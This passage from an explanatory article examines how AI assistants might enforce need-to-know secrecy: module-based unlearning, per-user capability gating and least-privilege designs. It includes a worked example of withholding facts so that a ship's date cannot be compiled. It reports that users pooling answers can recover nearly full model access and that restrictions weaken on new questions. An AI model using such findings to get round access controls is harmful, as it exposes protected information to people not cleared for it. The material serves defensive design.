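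Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with the obvious but expensive alternative of training a separate model for each group of users, without the data that group may not see. On a collection of children's stories, GRAM predicted permitted topics about as well as a conventional model that had completed 95% of its training, and the separate models did about as well as one that had completed 96%. For one removed topic, the figures were 61% for GRAM and 65% for the separate models. The removed topic was still partly predictable, presumably because the models learned a good deal about it from the other stories. GRAM also removed real subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, and its results stayed close to those of the separate models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

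That is encouraging for broad subjects, but a compartment can be as narrow as one operation, and the tests covered at most 20 removable topics. If the pieces of a secret appear in unrestricted documents, the core is trained on those pieces, and switching off a module doesn't remove them.

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) instead restrict parts of a single finished model differently for each user. They also examine what several users could reach by pooling their answers. If each user's restrictions affect a different part of the model, the group can reach everything that at least one member can. In tests on a small model, the combined access of users with different restrictions was close to that of the unrestricted model, and in three cases identical to it. The restrictions were also much weaker on new questions than on those used to choose them.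 The method isn't ready to protect secrets, but its way of assessing a group is useful. An agency that sets permissions one person at a time should also check what the people in an office could learn together.

### Access limited to the task

An assistant could also enforce need-to-know by giving people only the data their current task requires. Roland and colleagues cite the general principle of least privilege, which limits permissions to what a task needs. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies this principle to the model itself, proposing a single system that operators can run at several levels of privilege, each limiting what the model can compute.

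For compilation, the agency doesn't have to withhold every piece. In the ship example, it could keep one of the four facts from people who don't need it:

| Fact withheld | Days still possible from the other three |
|---|---|
| High tides | 1 |
| Last food delivery | 7 |
| Tugs' absence | 3 |
| Next pier booking | 2 |

Withholding the tide table would achieve nothing, because the other three facts give the date without it. Withholding the delivery schedule would leave seven possible days, and the clerk could not narrow them down further through the assistant, however patient he was, though he could still ask a friend in the supply office.

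This kind of restriction disrupts little work if few people need the restricted fact. The base's supply staff need the delivery schedule every day, so the agency would have to withhold either the pier bookings or the tug roster from them instead. It would also have to end each exemption when the task ends, or people would accumulate permissions as they move from job to job. The Pentagon is pushing its staff to share more data, and a commander who wants a quick answer about a ship's readiness may not accept an assistant without access to the food delivery schedule.
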